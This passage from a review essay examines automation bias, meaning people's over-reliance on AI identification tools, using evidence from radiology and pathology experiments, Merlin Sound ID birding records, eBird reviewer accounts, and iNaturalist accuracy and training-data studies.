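An earlier experiment in radiology found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each shown with a suggested assessment that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 19.8% of those with wrong ones. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

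These figures show that experience gives only partial protection, but not how much harm a real system would do. The researchers chose which images would get wrong advice and what it would say, whereas a working system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and radiologists who use it can learn which. Collins's objection also applies. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, and they had no way of knowing that three in ten of the later ones would be wrong.

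Comparing readers' accuracy with correct suggestions to their accuracy with wrong ones also exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, so the gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. If, hypothetically, these readers were right 60% of the time without suggestions, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 40 points.

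*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, includes a mammography experiment on automation bias among its nine main studies. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with design limitations, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The benefits have stronger support, and people can do better with an AI than without it even if they are bad at catching its mistakes. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

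The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI, so its 28 participants saw mistakes that a real system had made. Its automation bias rate of 7% cannot be compared directly with the mammogram results, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, whereas Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy on only the images with wrong advice. For a comparable measure, Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

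The pathology professionals were also fairly stubborn. They crossed the 25% threshold to the AI's side in only 67 of the 560 assessments. Most had more than ten years of experience, and the task was routine in their work.

### Why some studies find no automation bias

Studies of automation bias may disagree partly because only some of them test people on their own work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) list eight studies that found automation bias (one is listed twice, making nine entries) and four that did not. Five of those that found it hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Others recruited experts but gave them an unfamiliar task. In one, medical students labelled articles by topic.

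All four studies that found no automation bias had experts doing work that matched their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing such work did find it, but the evidence was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations and did the minimum.

This is plausible, but the survey can't separate motivation from knowledge, because experts doing their own work have more of both. Beck and colleagues found that offering money for accuracy made no difference, but the incentive was weak because the bonus was small and nine in ten people wouldn't get it. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, and wrong advice still misled them badly.

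Volunteers, like professionals, choose their subject and often care about it, but many know little more about it than an online worker would. These studies overstate the problem for citizen science if people rely too much on suggestions mainly because they are indifferent to the task. If the main reason is that they can't tell when the machine is wrong, the results for inexperienced participants are the better guide. The insect and bird experiments support this second explanation, at least for beginners.

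### Conditions that raise or lower overreliance

Inexperience is the predictor of overreliance with the most consistent support. It was associated with overreliance among birders and radiologists, and in the pathology experiment people with more years in the field gave less weight to the AI's estimate. People who had been more confident in their unaided answers also gave it less weight, though this effect was small and borderline. In contrast, people who felt more confident while using the AI's estimate had relied on it more. A volunteer's certainty about an app-assisted record may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the volunteer checked it.

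Inexperience is also the condition researchers have come closest to testing on volunteers, since Morrison and colleagues recruited through birding groups. But those birders were paid to identify selected photographs, and nobody has shown the same difference between beginners and experts in records sent to a real project.

People also miss more wrong answers when the errors are harder to spot, especially when spotting them takes specialist knowledge. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that contained a spelling mistake or altered digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure. This last kind of mistake resembles a wrong species name that only somebody who knows the relevant field mark can reject. In one of the tables, the AI's figure was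 right, but only 21% accepted it because recognising that it was right took knowledge most people lacked.

The same pattern appears with birds. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the wrong names that people most often failed to reject. Twenty-one people accepted "western gull" for a California gull, 17 accepted "common tern" for a Forster's tern, and 12 accepted "American crow" for a fish crow. Birders also find these pairs hard to tell apart. The counts show which species people confuse, not a general error rate, and they come from experiment participants rather than project volunteers.

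The evidence on early successes is mixed. Nourani and colleagues showed some participants all the correct insect names first and others all the wrong ones first. Among the trained participants, those who saw the correct names first began with high trust, which fell as the mistakes appeared. Those who saw the wrong names first began with low trust, and it mostly stayed low even though the system became perfect by the end. One of them noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". For novices the order made no significant difference, probably because they couldn't tell the correct names from the wrong ones.

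Beck and colleagues found no effect from three right or three wrong suggestions at the start. Three may be too few. The insect experiment used about twenty of each in a row, but it measured trust rather than the answers people gave. The mammogram experiment cannot show whether the order matters, because every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first. The participants in the insect experiment were online workers and a trained group of students and practitioners in entomology and related fields, not project volunteers. A new Merlin user who starts with common garden birds will usually see a run of correct names, so the effect of such a run would be worth testing.

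Time pressure seems to make the errors from overreliance larger but not more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology professionals ten seconds per image for half of the images. Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 assessments each, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the images, people also moved further towards the AI's estimate with the countdown. The average weight they gave it, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

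Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to rule out a difference in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed by their caseload rather than by a clock. Neither kind of pressure is quite like that on a birder whose bird is about to fly off, and none of the bird, insect or mushroom experiments varied the time available. Volunteers who have taken a photograph can look at it for as long as they like, so time pressure probably matters more for sightings and sounds that nobody recorded.

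Of the conditions, low stakes has the least direct evidence. That evidence comes mainly from Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison of studies that also differed in many other ways. Participants in the mushroom experiments all had to imagine a dangerous meal, so there was no low-stakes group for comparison. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of Merlin users, describes using the app as generally low-stakes but found that users feel some vulnerability when they rely on it. None of these experiments compared how carefully volunteers check a name for a personal list with how carefully they check one that scientists will use.

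## Bird sounds: what the observer hears and what the app reports

Somebody who identifies a bird by its song often has less evidence to check than the people in the photograph experiments. The song may last two seconds and the bird may never show itself, so the observer has only a memory, a name on the phone and perhaps a recording. Many people get that name from Merlin's Sound ID feature, which Cornell released in June 2021. According to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Birding reaches new highs on Global Big Day 2026* (2026), 2.1 million people used Merlin on 9 May 2026, the day of an annual worldwide bird count.

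Unlike most research on automation bias, the evidence about Sound ID comes from birding. But most of it concerns the app's accuracy, so it is of little use for estimating how often birders accept the app's mistakes.

### From the microphone to the checklist

Sound ID records through the phone's microphone, and Goodman reports in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in point-count surveys* that people are still better at picking up distant birds. Grant Van Horn, Sound ID's lead developer, told Nakano in *The Power of Suggestion Part II* that the noise of users walking or talking while the app records drowns out the birds and lowers recall. An observer can get closer to the bird and then stand still. They can also tell roughly where a song is coming from and look there, whereas the app's list of names gives no direction.

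Merlin next turns the sound into a spectrogram. Hoffman and Van Horn (2021) describe their settings in *From Sound to Images, Part 1*. The audio has 22,050 measurements of air pressure per second. The software takes 512 of them at a time, about 23 milliseconds of sound, and calculates how loud each pitch is. It then moves forward 128 measurements and repeats the calculation. The results are placed side by side to form the spectrogram, with low pitches at the bottom and high pitches at the top.

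The spectrogram gives every octave the same height. This made the model more accurate, but it squeezes high-pitched sounds together at the top, where they may be harder to tell apart. Observers can look at the spectrogram on the screen, but beginners may not know what to look for.

The model analyzes three seconds of sound at a time. In Hoffman and Van Horn's early tests, shorter clips often cut out useful context and longer ones made the model more expensive to train. Three seconds is too short for some species. The Philadelphia vireo and the much more common red-eyed vireo have very similar songs, and Audubon says that listeners can tell them apart by the pace of the song as it unfolds. Van Horn also says that Sound ID can "jump the gun" when two songs begin alike. An observer who keeps listening therefore has evidence that the model did not use.

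Repeated suggestions don't make up for the short window. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID*, a post for birders in Wisconsin, warns that "Merlin IDed it 20 times" is no more useful than a single identification, because the app can misidentify the same sound repeatedly. The 20 identifications are therefore not independent evidence. The post lists worm-eating warblers and chipping sparrows, the two species in the Enfield case, among the trilling birds that Merlin sometimes misidentifies.

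The model is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numbers until its answers match those of experts. Hoffman and Van Horn say in *Behind the Scenes of Sound ID in Merlin* that they trained the first version on 140 hours of audio with birds and 126 hours without birds, including whistling and car noise. Experts had marked exactly when each bird sang. Earlier models often learned from whole recordings with a single label, so if a nuthatch recording had a wren in the background, a model could learn to call the wren a nuthatch.

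Merlin needs more than 100 good recordings to learn a species, and only 20% of the world's bird species have that many, according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Merlin Sound ID*. If Merlin hasn't learned the species that is singing, it can only omit the bird or misidentify it. An observer who doesn't know the local birds can't easily notice the mistake.

Before adding a species to the app, the developers aim for 90% precision and 70% recall. If a species just meets this standard, the app would miss it in three out of ten cases, and one in ten reports of it would be wrong. Van Horn told Nakano that the developers tuned the app for beginners, and that a version for eBird might have higher precision and lower recall. An extra suggestion may lead a beginner to a new bird, but it could also become a false record if it is entered in a database.

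Merlin also uses the place and date. Van Horn told Popular Science in *Birders behold* that in New York City on a July day, eBird records narrow the possibilities from about 450 species to about 40. This prevents many absurd answers, but the Wisconsin post describes two side effects. Merlin may never suggest a rare bird that is present, and may name a more common one instead. A single earlier record of a rare bird at that place and season may also make the app more likely to suggest it.

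eBird's *Ways for the community to help* confirms that Merlin gets its likely species from sightings that birders submit. If somebody enters a wrong suggestion and a reviewer accepts it, the record could therefore make the same mistake more likely for the next user. How often this happens is unknown. Observers can at least make sure that the app has their location.

Sound ID then shows the species' name and picture before the observer has entered anything, unlike eBird's check on uploaded photographs. In guidance that Nakano reprints, Cornell calls Merlin's suggestions "just a starting point" and tells users not to report a species they haven't considered independently. Users can tap a name to see and hear the sound that prompted it.

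Cornell recommends checking Merlin's identifications against the bird's range and season. A match adds little because Merlin has already used the place and date, but a mismatch is a good reason for doubt. Habitat, behaviour and a view of the bird are more useful because the sound model had none of this information. A birder writing for 10,000 Birds was looking for eagle owls in a quarry in northern Greece when Merlin reported one. He never confirmed it, but suspected that Merlin was right because the app had no information about the quarry or what he hoped to find.

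Finally, the observer decides whether to add the species to an eBird checklist. Unless the observer describes the sound or attaches a recording, a reviewer sees a species name, a place and a time, which look the same whether the observer recognised the song or copied the name from the app.

### Counting birds with and without Merlin

Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys*, compared Merlin with people in a forest preserve in Maine. In a point count, a surveyor stands in one place for a fixed time, often ten minutes, and notes every bird seen or heard. They made 144 paired counts, each with a human result and a Merlin result:

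| | People | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 382 | 222 |
| Precision | 92% | 86% |
| Species that only they identified correctly | 8 | 4 |

People made 72% more detections than Merlin, while the difference in precision was fairly small. But Merlin reported 12 species that were not there. This kind of mistake can be hard to see in a precision figure because precision is calculated from detections, many of which may be of one common bird. If an app correctly reports a robin at nine stops and wrongly reports a rare warbler at the tenth, its precision is 90%, but one of the two species on the day's list is wrong.

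LPO Tarn's *Intelligence artificielle à l'écoute des oiseaux* (2025), a French bird group's summary of the study, names the four species that only Merlin found, none of them exotic: the chipping sparrow, eastern phoebe, palm warbler and song sparrow. People found eight species that Merlin missed, three of them by sight: a barred owl, a Cooper's hawk and a pine siskin. The owl was silent, so no sound app could have detected it. A birder who spends the count looking at the phone may also miss a silent bird.

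When Goodman and colleagues ran Merlin on two devices at once, the lists differed in 57% of counts, perhaps because of microphone quality or the position of the device. The birder at 10,000 Birds repeatedly gets a Savi's warbler on his phone, though he is sure there are none within 100 miles and friends running Merlin beside him have never got one. A species that only one of two phones reports deserves extra suspicion, but a species that both report may still be wrong, because both may have misidentified the same sound.

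The study compared performance and did not measure deference. It doesn't show what surveyors do when Merlin contradicts them, or how many of the 12 false species they would have put on their own lists. With Merlin's help, the same people might have found more birds, accepted more mistakes, or both. Goodman and colleagues propose using Merlin as a second observer, with a person settling disagreements. How well this works depends on how well people settle them, which the counts did not test.

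### Mockingbirds and missed birds

Another weakness of the three-second window is that when a northern mockingbird imitates another species, the app often names the species being copied. A male can imitate the songs of up to 150 species. For *Mocking Bird (Mimus polyglottos) calls potentially confound acoustic indices of bird diversity*, Kalta and Gregory (2024) placed recorders on ten ranches in north Texas, ran 137 hours of audio through Merlin, and accepted or rejected each species it reported. On average, about 19% of the reports were wrong, and mockingbirds caused about 31% of those errors.

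In one recording, Merlin correctly reported a mockingbird but also reported a northern bobwhite, a kind of quail, that the mockingbird was imitating. Listening for longer can reveal the imitation, because a mockingbird typically repeats a borrowed song two to four times in quick succession and may then switch to another species' song. Kalta and Gregory used this pattern to identify probable imitations. They had only sound as evidence, so the 31% depends on how well the pattern distinguishes mockingbirds from the species they imitate.

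For a smaller sample of 13.7 hours, they also had a researcher identify species while the app ran, to find birds that Merlin missed. False reports made up about 8% of the results and missed birds about 21%. Somebody who copied Merlin's list would therefore have made more omission errors than commission errors. eBird's filters are poorly suited to catching omissions because they check only the species that are on a checklist.

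Automation bias could affect the study's own figures. In the main analysis, the researchers judged names that Merlin had already supplied. If they sometimes accepted a wrong one, the true error rate was higher than 19%.

Kalta and Gregory also ran 20 five-minute segments through Merlin four times each. The number of species was the same 91% of the time, but the species listed were only about 75% similar from one run to another. Different microphones may therefore not fully explain the mismatched lists in Maine. A birder with a saved recording can easily run it again, and a species that doesn't reappear needs better evidence.

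### "Confirmed by Merlin"

Some of these mistakes reach eBird, where volunteer reviewers see them. Marie Hosch, who reviewed records for northeast Florida, told 10,000 Birds that the biggest recurring mistake was assuming that Sound ID is always correct, especially among observers who don't know the species. Some people report extremely rare birds with no description except "confirmed by Merlin". When they include audio, it usually shows that the identification is wrong.

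A useful description might mention the pitch and pace of the song, whether it changed, where the bird was, and why the observer ruled out similar species. The reviewer could then check these details against other species. "Confirmed by Merlin" gives the reviewer only the app's suggestion. It also implies that the observer identified the bird and the app agreed, when the app may have been the only source. According to the Wisconsin post, "Merlin IDed it" is not a valid comment on a record that eBird has flagged.

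Tim Carney, a reviewer in Maryland, told Audubon that he might have to email observers for more evidence on as many as 50 reports in a typical migration season. His workload then grew dramatically, which he attributes to more birders relying on Sound ID. He has also seen a sharp rise in reports of Philadelphia vireos. Jason Thiele, a reviewer in Wisconsin, says even experienced birders struggle to tell these from red-eyed vireos. Hosch marks a record as unconfirmed if the observer doesn't reply to questions. Some of those reports may have been correct, and a proper description could have confirmed them.

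These accounts are testimony, and none gives the share of Merlin-based records that are wrong. Reviewers could not easily work out that share from the records they see. They mostly see unusual reports, so they miss birds misidentified as common local species. They may also not realise that a good record was Merlin-assisted, because an observer who followed up a suggestion and described the bird well has no need to mention the app. Since the number of Merlin users has been growing, reviewers would also receive more bad reports even if each user made no more mistakes than before.

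### How the app can improve observation

A suggestion can also lead people to collect more direct evidence. Nakano, a novice birder, finds that Merlin encourages him to keep listening and gives him a particular species to look for. Lewis, a writer in Maryland, used it to track down a wood thrush he could hear but not see, then watched the bird gathering nest material. The birder at 10,000 Birds says he is fairly good at identifying birds by ear, but Merlin quite often detects them before he does.

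These observers treated the name as a reason to look. Someone who expects a particular species may still mistake a poorly seen bird of another species for it. The birdwatcher in Enfield avoided this by doubting the first glimpse and waiting for a better view.

Merlin may help people with hearing loss most. Drew Weber, its project manager, told Popular Science that hard-of-hearing users were thrilled with the live spectrogram. It shows them that a bird is singing and what the song looks like even when they cannot hear it, so they have evidence besides the name the app reports.

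Merlin may also fill gaps in the data. Weber told Audubon that the Merlin team had noticed more detections of Tennessee warblers, blackpoll warblers and golden-crowned kinglets. These birds have high-pitched songs, so people who have lost some high-frequency hearing easily miss them, and eBird probably contains too few records of them. Weber thinks birders have probably overlooked Philadelphia vireos too.

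The extra vireo reports that worry reviewers could therefore be mistakes, real birds that people used to miss, or both. An expert could find out by checking a random sample of the recordings behind them. Some caution is already warranted because, according to the Wisconsin post, Merlin confused the two vireos so often that the developers removed the Philadelphia vireo as a possible answer.

### Effects on eBird and long-term surveys

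Even correct suggestions can make population trends misleading. Suppose birders without an app notice 50% of the kinglets near them, and birders with one notice 70%. If everybody starts using the app, reports of kinglets will rise by 40% with no change in the number of kinglets. Researchers who estimate trends try to separate changes in bird populations from changes in how people observe them, but to account for Merlin's effect they need to know who used it and when.

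Sovon, which runs bird surveys in the Netherlands, announced in *Met Merlin en BirdNET het veld in?* (2024) that from the next breeding season it would ask everyone in its breeding-bird survey whether they used recognition apps in the field. Sattler and Roodbergen's *Introducing AMOG* (2025), written for the European Bird Census Council, warns that such apps may introduce "biases of unknown magnitude" into long-term data. BTO's *Survey essentials* says the organisation doesn't yet understand how the apps might affect its long-term results. Both BTO and BirdWatch Ireland ask volunteers to add only birds they have confirmed by sight or hearing.

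eBird's researchers have developed a way to track changes in individual observers, but it does not measure the effect of adopting Merlin. Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, created an index of how each person's detection rate changes from year to year. Earlier models assumed that it stayed the same or rose steadily with experience. The new index can rise and fall, and including it improved predictions of where most species occur.

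Crowley and colleagues mention new tools as one possible reason for such changes, along with learning and ageing. If an observer's index rises after they install Merlin, the cause could be the app or another spring spent listening to warblers. Researchers could separate the two if they knew when each observer started using the app and compared users with similar people who didn't use it. They would also need to examine species separately, since Merlin may greatly increase reports of one high-pitched bird and barely affect reports of others. A higher detection rate also doesn't show whether the additional identifications are correct.

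Audubon reported that eBird's team was investigating whether Merlin adds bias to the database or removes it, but had no answer yet. The question is more urgent because Cornell plans an update that will send Merlin's identifications to eBird automatically, according to TechRadar's *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database* (2026). In a Guardian interview excerpted on Suzanne's Mom's Blog, Jessie Barry of the Merlin project argued that this data will help scientists understand bird populations better, and that research teams will deal with problems in its quality.

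Richard Gregory of the RSPB, a British bird charity, welcomed the app's popularity but told the Guardian that it had identified his dachshund as a mallard. At present, someone has to add a detection like this to a checklist. If detections go to eBird automatically, mistakes could enter the database without anyone accepting them. These errors could distort the data, particularly if eBird mixed automatic detections with birds that people had identified themselves, although they would no longer result from automation bias on the observer's part. A Finnish app launched in 2023 addresses part of the problem by storing all of its audio so that researchers can check the identifications later (Ovaskainen et al., 2025).

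### What beginners learn

Merlin could also affect how well people identify birds in the future. In *Does Using Artificial Intelligence in Citizen Science Support Volunteers’ Learning?*, Pankiv and Kloetzer (2024) randomly assigned computer science students with no background in ornithology to three groups. One group used eBird and identified birds themselves, another used Merlin to identify birds from photographs or sounds, and a control group did no birding. All three groups took a test of bird knowledge before and after.

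Even a short time in the project improved the students' knowledge of familiar local birds, and the eBird group did better than the Merlin group on the final test. In interviews, students suggested that this was because they learned more when they had to search for the answer. Searching requires looking closely at a bird and comparing it with several possibilities, which Merlin can make unnecessary.

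Nakano reports that 26% of the eBird group did not complete the final test, compared with 6% of the Merlin group. The difference suggests that Merlin may keep beginners involved. It also makes the test results harder to interpret, because the students who left may have been the ones learning least.

A made-up example shows how much uneven dropout could matter. Suppose an eBird group and a Merlin group each have 100 students, of whom 75 would score 60 and 25 would score 40. If 26 people leave the eBird group, including all the weaker students, those who remain will average 60. If six of the weaker students leave the Merlin group, the rest will average about 56. The eBird group would appear to have learned more even though the two methods were equally good, and random assignment at the start would not prevent this.

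If Merlin does weaken learning, it could leave observers less able to reject its errors. To reject a mistaken "Philadelphia vireo", a birder has to know that the red-eyed vireo exists, that it sounds very similar, and what to listen for. Someone who has let the app name every vireo may know none of this. The idea is plausible because expert birders were better than beginners at rejecting wrong advice in the photograph experiment by Morrison and colleagues.

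Pankiv and Kloetzer tested what students knew about birds, not how they responded to wrong suggestions, so it remains untested whether people who learn less because they use Merlin also accept more of its errors. Researchers could test this by adding a final stage to a similar experiment. They would play both groups a mix of recordings that Merlin had identified correctly and incorrectly, show them Merlin's answers, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

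## Photographs: suggested names, agreeing votes and training data

Later identifiers can check a photograph, but not a birdsong that nobody recorded. On iNaturalist, anybody who doubts a name can open the picture and propose another. But a second user can also agree with a wrong name in one click, and the labelled picture may then help train the model that suggested the name. This could create a feedback loop in which the software learns its own mistakes as if people had confirmed them. There is good evidence for some steps of the loop, but users and researchers have only inferred others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from citizen science, but most of it is about records and software, not about how volunteers decide.

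### From a suggested name to research grade

A user might photograph a wild plant and pick the first name on iNaturalist's list. If a second user thinks the picture looks about right and clicks "agree", those two matching votes can be enough for research grade. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues write in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that anyone may identify and that experts' votes carry no extra weight. Each week iNaturalist exports new research-grade records with suitable licences to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), where researchers can download them. It also sends GBIF later corrections, but these don't reach researchers who have already downloaded the data.

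All of this is documented except what the two people were thinking. iNaturalist marks names that users chose from its suggestions, but a user can choose a suggested name without relying on it. In comments on iNaturalist's (2024) post announcing its third accuracy test, several experienced users say they pick from the list to save typing on a phone or to avoid misspelling a Latin name.

The second vote is even harder to interpret, because an "agree" looks the same whether or not the user checked the picture. One commenter found a bracket fungus with a species name that an inexperienced user had accepted from the software. The commenter thought the picture showed only enough to identify the order, a much broader group, and suspected that the observer had "probably just selected the first suggestion". The commenter may well be right, but there is no way to confirm this from the record.

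Callaghan and colleagues cite a study of the history of identifications on iNaturalist (Campbell and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that most identifiers are experienced. This makes a careless second vote less likely on average. But someone who has identified thousands of birds may know little about fungi, and one careless agreeing vote is enough to confirm a wrong record.

A third person could still catch the mistake, but another commenter says that research-grade records often have only two precise identifications and that few people go back to check them. A single disagreement removes research grade from a record with two votes, but getting the right name accepted takes more work. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a regular identifier describes having to call in one person after another to outvote wrong names. Some of the observers had left the site years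 earlier and were no longer there to withdraw their votes.

### Records begun with and without a suggestion

The most detailed comparison of records that did and didn't start with a machine suggestion comes from Bürger and Chory (2024), in *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist*. *Castilleja*, the paintbrushes, is a genus of about 200 wildflower species that often look alike and interbreed. Bürger and Chory downloaded the identification histories of 105,218 research-grade paintbrush observations and compared the first name on each with the final one:

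| | First name came from computer vision | First name did not |
|---|---|---|
| First name matched the research-grade name | 53.3% | 48.5% |
| Median time to research grade | 3.5 days | 7 days 18 hours |
| Mean time to research grade | 4 months 3 days | 5 months 10 days |

The means are much longer than the medians because some records took a very long time. Even the faster group was slow by iNaturalist's standards. Bürger and Chory cite an earlier study in which the median across the whole site had fallen to just over four hours by 2021.

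These histories show that people often change the first name. Some changes only made a correct name more precise, since about a fifth of the observations had at some point carried just the genus name. But 29.5% had carried the name of the wrong paintbrush species before they reached research grade, so people clearly do correct some of the software's mistakes.

It is less clear that suggestions made the records more accurate. Bürger and Chory treated the research-grade name as correct without rechecking it, and they acknowledge that one or more users may have confirmed a wrong first name. If that happened, the study would count the wrong suggestion as a success. For example, if 50 of 100 suggested names are right and users correct 47 of the 50 wrong ones, the first and final names would match in 53 cases. The three uncorrected records might also reach research grade quickly, because nobody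 disputed them.

Observers also chose whether to use a suggestion, and they may have done so more often for clear photographs or for species that are easier to recognise, which would produce the same differences in the table. A better test would take a random sample from each group and have botanists name the plants without seeing any earlier identification. If wrong names remained more often in the group that began with suggestions, that would be much stronger evidence of harm.

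The most common mistake was identifying *Castilleja densiflora* as *C. exserta*, while the reverse was much rarer. All these errors came from areas where both species grow, so location could not distinguish them. The position of the stigma, the part of the flower that receives pollen, can help. Bürger and Chory suggest letting experienced users mark such features on photographs so that the model learns to give them more weight. This would only help with pictures that show the stigma, and a beginner who accepts the first suggested name has no reason to photograph it.

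### How the photographs train the next model

iNaturalist's software learns from the photographs and names that its users supply. According to loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, a post on iNaturalist's blog, a species joins the model once it has around 100 photographs from 60 observations. The model released in January 2026 covered 112,613 species and other groups and used data from the previous November. iNaturalist releases a new version every month or two, and iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* describes a training set that was growing by more than a million photographs a month.

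iNaturalist estimated in early 2024 that about 350,000 observations combined photographs of different organisms under one name, and said that these distort the training of its model. Those errors come from the way people upload pictures, so they don't show that the software is learning from its own bad suggestions. To show that, researchers would have to find wrong labels that began as suggestions and show that these labels changed a later model's suggestions. Neither the *Castilleja* study nor iNaturalist's accuracy tests did this.

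If the loop does cause harm, it probably harms rare species most. Ten wrong pictures are a tenth of the training data for a species that has just reached 100 photographs, but one in 10,000 for a species with 100,000. If the ten pictures show ten unrelated plants, they might do little harm, but if they all show the same look-alike, the model could learn to treat the two species as one.

iNaturalist's routine checks would probably miss this kind of error. loarie explains that the developers test each new model on research-grade observations that it did not see in training. If identifiers have regularly given species A the name of species B, a model that repeats their mistake will score as correct.

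Corrections, like errors, reach the model through its training data. When users correct enough pictures misidentified as a particular species, that species can drop out of the next version because too few examples remain. The quality of the training data therefore depends on whether people correct wrong names faster than they add them. The best evidence on this is the accuracy of the accepted records.

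### What the 95% figure measures

In January 2024 iNaturalist drew a random sample of 1,000 observations and asked users with some record of identifying those species to review them. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that reviewers judged 95% of the 534 research-grade observations in the sample correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. Reviewers chose a different organism for eight of the 13 incorrect observations and thought the name was too precise for the evidence in three. The other two mixed pictures of different organisms.

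The second round gave 97%, and the third and fourth, each with 10,000 observations, gave 95% again. Callaghan and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which 1% of research-grade records were incorrect and 8% uncertain, leaving about 91% correct. This figure is lower because reviewers were uncertain about more records, even though the share they judged incorrect had fallen.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that bad suggestions have already overwhelmed the database. However, iNaturalist had about 108 million research-grade records at the time of the first test, so a 2% error rate would still mean around two million errors. The published percentages do not separate records that began with a suggestion from those that did not.

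The reviewers could also see the existing names. Several users objected that this invited reviewers to agree, and iNaturalist staff acknowledged a concern that some would confirm species they could not identify themselves. A staff member replied that the test was meant to measure the records, not the reviewers' skill, and another user pointed out that experts in museums also see earlier labels. That is a reasonable defence of the method for everyday checking, but it is weaker here because the concern is that people agree too readily with a name already on the screen.

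Accepting computer vision suggestions could also qualify someone to review other people's records on iNaturalist. Reviewers needed three "improving" identifications, meaning that they had been the first to propose a name that others later supported, and these could be on their own photographs. One user who received a record from the genus *Diplotaxis* to review had only ever identified three members of the genus, all in their own observations, using computer vision suggestions that they could not verify. The instructions told reviewers to give a broader name when unsure, which should have limited the damage.

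One commenter proposed a better test, in which two groups of reviewers would identify species that are hard to tell apart from others. One group would see the earlier names and the software's suggestions, and the other would see neither. The difference between the groups would measure how much the visible names sway people. This would be one of the few direct experiments on automation bias among citizen scientists. To separate the software's influence from that of other users, researchers would also need a third group that saw the earlier names but not the software's suggestions.

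Outside researchers have reached broadly similar results. In *Quantifying error in occurrence data* (White, Soltis and colleagues, 2023), botanists checked up to 500 research-grade records from each of ten plant families in the southeastern United States. They judged 84% correct, 1.3% incorrect and 14% impossible to decide from the pictures. The results were slightly worse for images of dried specimens from plant collections, with 76% correct and 3.3% incorrect. The botanists used an identification key, but they too could see the existing name, because it was in the file name on their screen.

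Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes how 50 experts checked plant records from three national parks. Research-grade records were 97% accurate, and records still awaiting confirmation were 88% accurate. Of the mistakes, 83% were in the right genus. Many plants in the region grow nowhere else, so research-grade records can be very accurate even where the flora is unusual.

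### Why a good average can hide bad results

A random sample of iNaturalist records consists mostly of common species, because those are what people mostly photograph. Suppose 950 of 1,000 records show common species and 97% of those are correct, while only 60% of the 50 records of rare species are. Overall accuracy would be about 95%, but a researcher studying the rare species would be using data in which two in five records are wrong.

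iNaturalist's first sample was heavily weighted in this way. Half of the observations belonged to species or groups with more than 16,000 records each. There were only 20 research-grade observations from Africa, and a user who examined them thought that nine of the 12 animal species were unmistakable. The test could hardly find out how well identifiers do with difficult African insects if there were almost none in the sample.

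Larger samples helped, but not enough for rare species. In the third round, research-grade records of common European fungi were 81% correct, with a plausible range of 68% to 91%. In iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024), staff combined 12,464 research-grade records from four rounds but still had too few records of any group of rare species to estimate accuracy confidently. They concluded that they would probably need to sample rare species deliberately.

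iNaturalist ran another round in December 2025, and by early 2026 users were discussing version 0.6, which again had 10,000 observations. According to the forum discussion, accuracy was lowest for species and groups with 100 or fewer observations and highest for those with more than 100,000. Fungi did relatively badly again. Many of the least-recorded species will not have reached the threshold for joining the computer vision model, so the software can't suggest them and any name it offers at species level must be wrong.

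The person who started the discussion noticed that recent observations had a higher share of wrong and uncertain names than old ones. A worsening feedback loop might produce this pattern, but other users offered a simpler explanation, which is that people have had more time to correct older records. Researchers could distinguish between the two by comparing records from different years at the same age, such as one year.

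### Plants that have just arrived

Location makes iNaturalist's suggestions better on average and much worse for a species that is new to an area. Charron, Julien and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants*, measured this for the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which tries to find invasive plants before they spread. They took 402 photographs of seven plants that are absent from Canada or very rare there, uploaded them to iNaturalist, and recorded only the first suggestion. They did this three times, with no location, with the location set to Ontario, and with it set to Ottawa. The share of wrong first suggestions rose sharply:

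| Plant | No location | Ontario | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aegilops cylindrica* (a grass) | 14% | 70% | 100% |
| *Alopecurus myosuroides* (a grass) | 14% | 89% | 100% |
| *Echium plantagineum* | 18% | 32% | 100% |
| *Eriochloa villosa* (a grass) | 14% | 62% | 88% |
| *Microstegium vimineum* (a grass) | 17% | 69% | 100% |
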